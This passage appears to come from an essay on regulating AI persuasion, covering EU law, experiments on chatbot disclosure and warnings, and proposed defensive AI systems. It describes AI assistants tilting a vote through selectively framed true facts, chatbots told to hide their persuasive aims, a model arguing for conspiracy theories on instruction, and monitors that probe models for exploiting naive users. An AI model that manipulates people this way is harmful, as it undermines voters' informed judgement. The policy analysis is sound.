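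Suppose the citizens' assembly already exists and ten million voters have to decide whether to keep it. Left to themselves, 5.1 million would vote to keep it and 4.9 million to abolish it. A popular AI assistant, made by a company that prefers the town councils, mentions the assembly's failures slightly more often than its successes. Everything it tells people is true. One supporter in 50 changes sides, which is 102,000 people, and the assembly loses by 4,000 votes.

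Article 5 would probably not apply. The European Commission excludes minor influence, and a slight tilt in true information may not count as impairing anyone's ability to decide. The harm is even harder to identify. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, but voters are not injured and do not lose their savings when the assembly closes. The Commission also considers wider harm to society and the number of people affected, but the effect on individuals must still be significant in each case.

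A lawyer could argue that families suffer economic harm because the councils will build fewer homes. The court would then have to decide whether the assembly was better than the councils at housing people, which is roughly what the voters had to decide. Rules about results work well against scams because nearly everyone agrees that losing one's savings is bad, but people disagree about whether a change to an institution is harmful.

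A rule about process avoids this problem, because a regulator can check whether the assistant was balanced without deciding whether the assembly was any good. But the bias would not be visible in a single conversation, so someone would have to compare thousands. Process rules may also target the wrong thing, since a model that obeyed a ban on manipulative tactics and personalized arguments could still be very persuasive. Manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success in Google DeepMind's study, and tailoring arguments to each person added less than half a point in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

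Models also don't always follow the spirit of a written rule. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, nearly always argued for conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Another approach is to inform the audience rather than restrict the persuader. Article 50 of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires companies to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI, and to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking requirement.

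In the week before Article 50 took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such a notice makes people harder to persuade. Each of 1,500 UK adults had a short conversation about one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for the policy. The researchers had told the chatbot to use facts and evidence and to hide its aim of persuading people. They divided participants at random into three groups:

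- The first group saw no notice, and moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale.
- The second saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, both before and during the conversation. They moved 13.1 points.
- The third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. They moved 6.3 points.

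The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, at least 98 per cent said afterwards that they had talked to one, and nearly 30 per cent of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. A label may be more useful on a social media post, where readers often can't tell who or what wrote it.

The result for the third group is more encouraging, especially since the researchers had presented the conversation to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. People who had read the instructions argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative, found the campaign's methods less acceptable, and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign.

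It is unclear which part of the notice made the difference. People have good reason to distrust a chatbot when they learn it has been told to hide its purpose, and an honest campaign would not give that instruction. The experiment may therefore overstate how much less persuasive an honest campaign would be if it published its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which people had been relatively easy to persuade, and they point out that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices.

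The EU's regulation on political advertising requires more than a plain label. Advertisers must identify political advertisements, name their sponsors, and explain how they use any personal data to choose who sees them. The regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest extending its approach to them. The disclosures would be binding and open to audit, because a campaign could otherwise lie about what its chatbot was for.

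### A warning before the conversation

A notice about a chatbot's purpose requires the cooperation of whoever runs it, but anyone can give a general warning about AI. Orchinik and Rand tested a general warning of one short paragraph in two experiments, in which 1,992 people talked to GPT-4.1 and 1,216 to Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. In the second experiment alone, its effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People's overall trust in AI hardly changed.

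In the close vote over the assembly, a warning that halved the assistant's influence would have saved the assembly by 98,000 votes, because only 51,000 supporters would have changed sides. But the warning might have weakened an accurate assistant's influence just as much. If a warning halves the influence of honest and misleading systems alike, people learn half as much from the honest ones, and are better off only if enough of the systems they meet are misleading.

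A few months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had found mixed evidence for every proposed remedy. Labels had not proved effective, and people who knew a lot about AI or used it often were as easy to deceive as anyone else. Perhaps a warning works because it is still fresh in people's minds when the conversation starts, in which case a lesson at school might do much less. The experiments measured people's views only right after they had talked to the AI.

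EU law does little to provide such warnings. The AI Act's section on AI literacy, which the EU rewrote in 2026, calls for companies to support the AI literacy of their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. It does not require them to teach the targets of AI persuasion.

### Tarsney's two safeguards

To bring people closer to semi-ideal conditions, Tarsney proposes two safeguards. He calls the first "extreme transparency". Anyone who publishes AI-generated content would have to disclose three things:

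- the exact version of the model, so that people could learn which models tend to mislead;
- the prompt, so that they could see whether someone had asked the model to mislead them;
- the full, unedited output, so that a campaign could not quote a trustworthy model selectively.

A leaflet could provide all this through a QR code. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr came close to testing the second requirement in an experiment where a notice showing people the chatbot's instructions halved persuasion.

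These disclosures would not reveal everything. A company could train a model to favour the councils, and the prompt would not show it. A campaign could also generate 1,000 leaflets and publish the most persuasive one in full. Readers would not see the other 999, much as the judge in the previous section saw only the result that the prosecutor chose to report. The campaign would also have to disclose how it chose the leaflet.

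Limits on AI persuasion are also hard to enforce. It is hard to hide a lasting watermark in a few sentences of text, so Tarsney prefers that companies keep records of what their models produce. This could work while the best models are available only through a few companies, but anyone who runs a freely available model on their own computer can avoid keeping records.

The second safeguard is what Tarsney calls defensive systems, separate AI systems that check AI-generated statements and add missing context. Such a system might attach a note to the assembly's leaflet explaining that a trial in one town cost twice its budget. Developers could train it by rewarding notes that bring people's beliefs closer to those that others reached after long study. It could also track which models and campaigns regularly mislead people. Governments could require these notes, companies could add them voluntarily,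 or charities could offer them through a web browser.

This may replace one persuader with another, since whoever trains the defensive system influences which omissions it mentions. The system could note that the trial went over budget but omit that three later trials did not, so readers would need another system to check it. Tarsney recognises the danger, and would make the notes compulsory only with very strong assurances of political neutrality. One suggestion is to train the system on feedback from a random sample of the population. But if most people already support the councils, they may find notes that favour the councils more helpful.

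Using a defensive system does move the problem, but it may also make it smaller. If the system can only add notes, readers still see the original argument, which an assistant that summarises the news could leave out. The defensive system also does not have to be as capable as the system it checks. Tarsney proposes giving the defensive system full information about the other system, and giving the other system as little information as possible about the defensive one. The defensive system could then run thousands of simulated conversations, erasing the other system's memory after each one, to test whether the other system takes advantage of people who seem naive.

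These advantages depend on having several defensive systems with different owners and training. If everyone in a country relied on the same one, a slight bias in its notes could decide the vote on the assembly as easily as the original assistant did.

### The case against strict limits

Strict limits on AI persuasion could protect bad institutions from sound arguments against them. Old institutions survive largely on habit, so they have less need to persuade anyone, while reformers have to change many people's minds. Suppose a court has taken bribes for decades, and an AI could explain the evidence to each citizen better than any journalist. If a law stopped the AI from doing so because it was too persuasive, citizens would continue to accept a court that did not deserve it. Ammann's worry about blocking legitimate changes of values also applies to such limits.

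Limits could also give an advantage to people who ignore them. Suppose each resident talks to two chatbots, one run by supporters of the assembly who disclose its purpose, and one run by opponents who illegally hide its purpose. If the effects in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment carried over and added up, the first chatbot would move residents 6.3 points towards the assembly and the second 12.6 points away from it. Residents would end up 6.3 points more hostile to the assembly because its supporters had obeyed the law. They might also think worse of the supporters for disclosing the chatbot's purpose.

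A third drawback, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that rules against manipulation will probably also restrict some beneficial uses of AI in education, emotional support and commerce, because manipulation is hard to target precisely.

These objections apply more strongly to limits on how persuasive an AI may be, or on which conclusions it may argue for, than to a duty to disclose. An AI with that duty could still present all its evidence against the court, and in the experiment about half the effect remained once people knew the chatbot's purpose. The duty would also apply to the court's defenders. Established institutions can use AI too, often with more money than their critics, so having no limits would not necessarily favour reform.

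The argument about unscrupulous speakers is partly an argument for better enforcement. Fraud also gives dishonest shops an advantage over honest ones, but few people conclude that it should be legal. Still, enforcement will sometimes fail, for instance against a foreign government using its own copy of a model. A general warning is useful then because it doesn't require the persuader's cooperation, though it may also weaken honest campaigns.

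A dictatorship that jails its critics could use a disclosure law to identify them, and could require a defensive system to attach the official view to everything they publish. A law could reduce the first danger by requiring a chatbot to reveal its purpose and instructions but not who is behind it. Dissidents would be safer, but voters in a democracy would no longer learn who was paying to persuade them.
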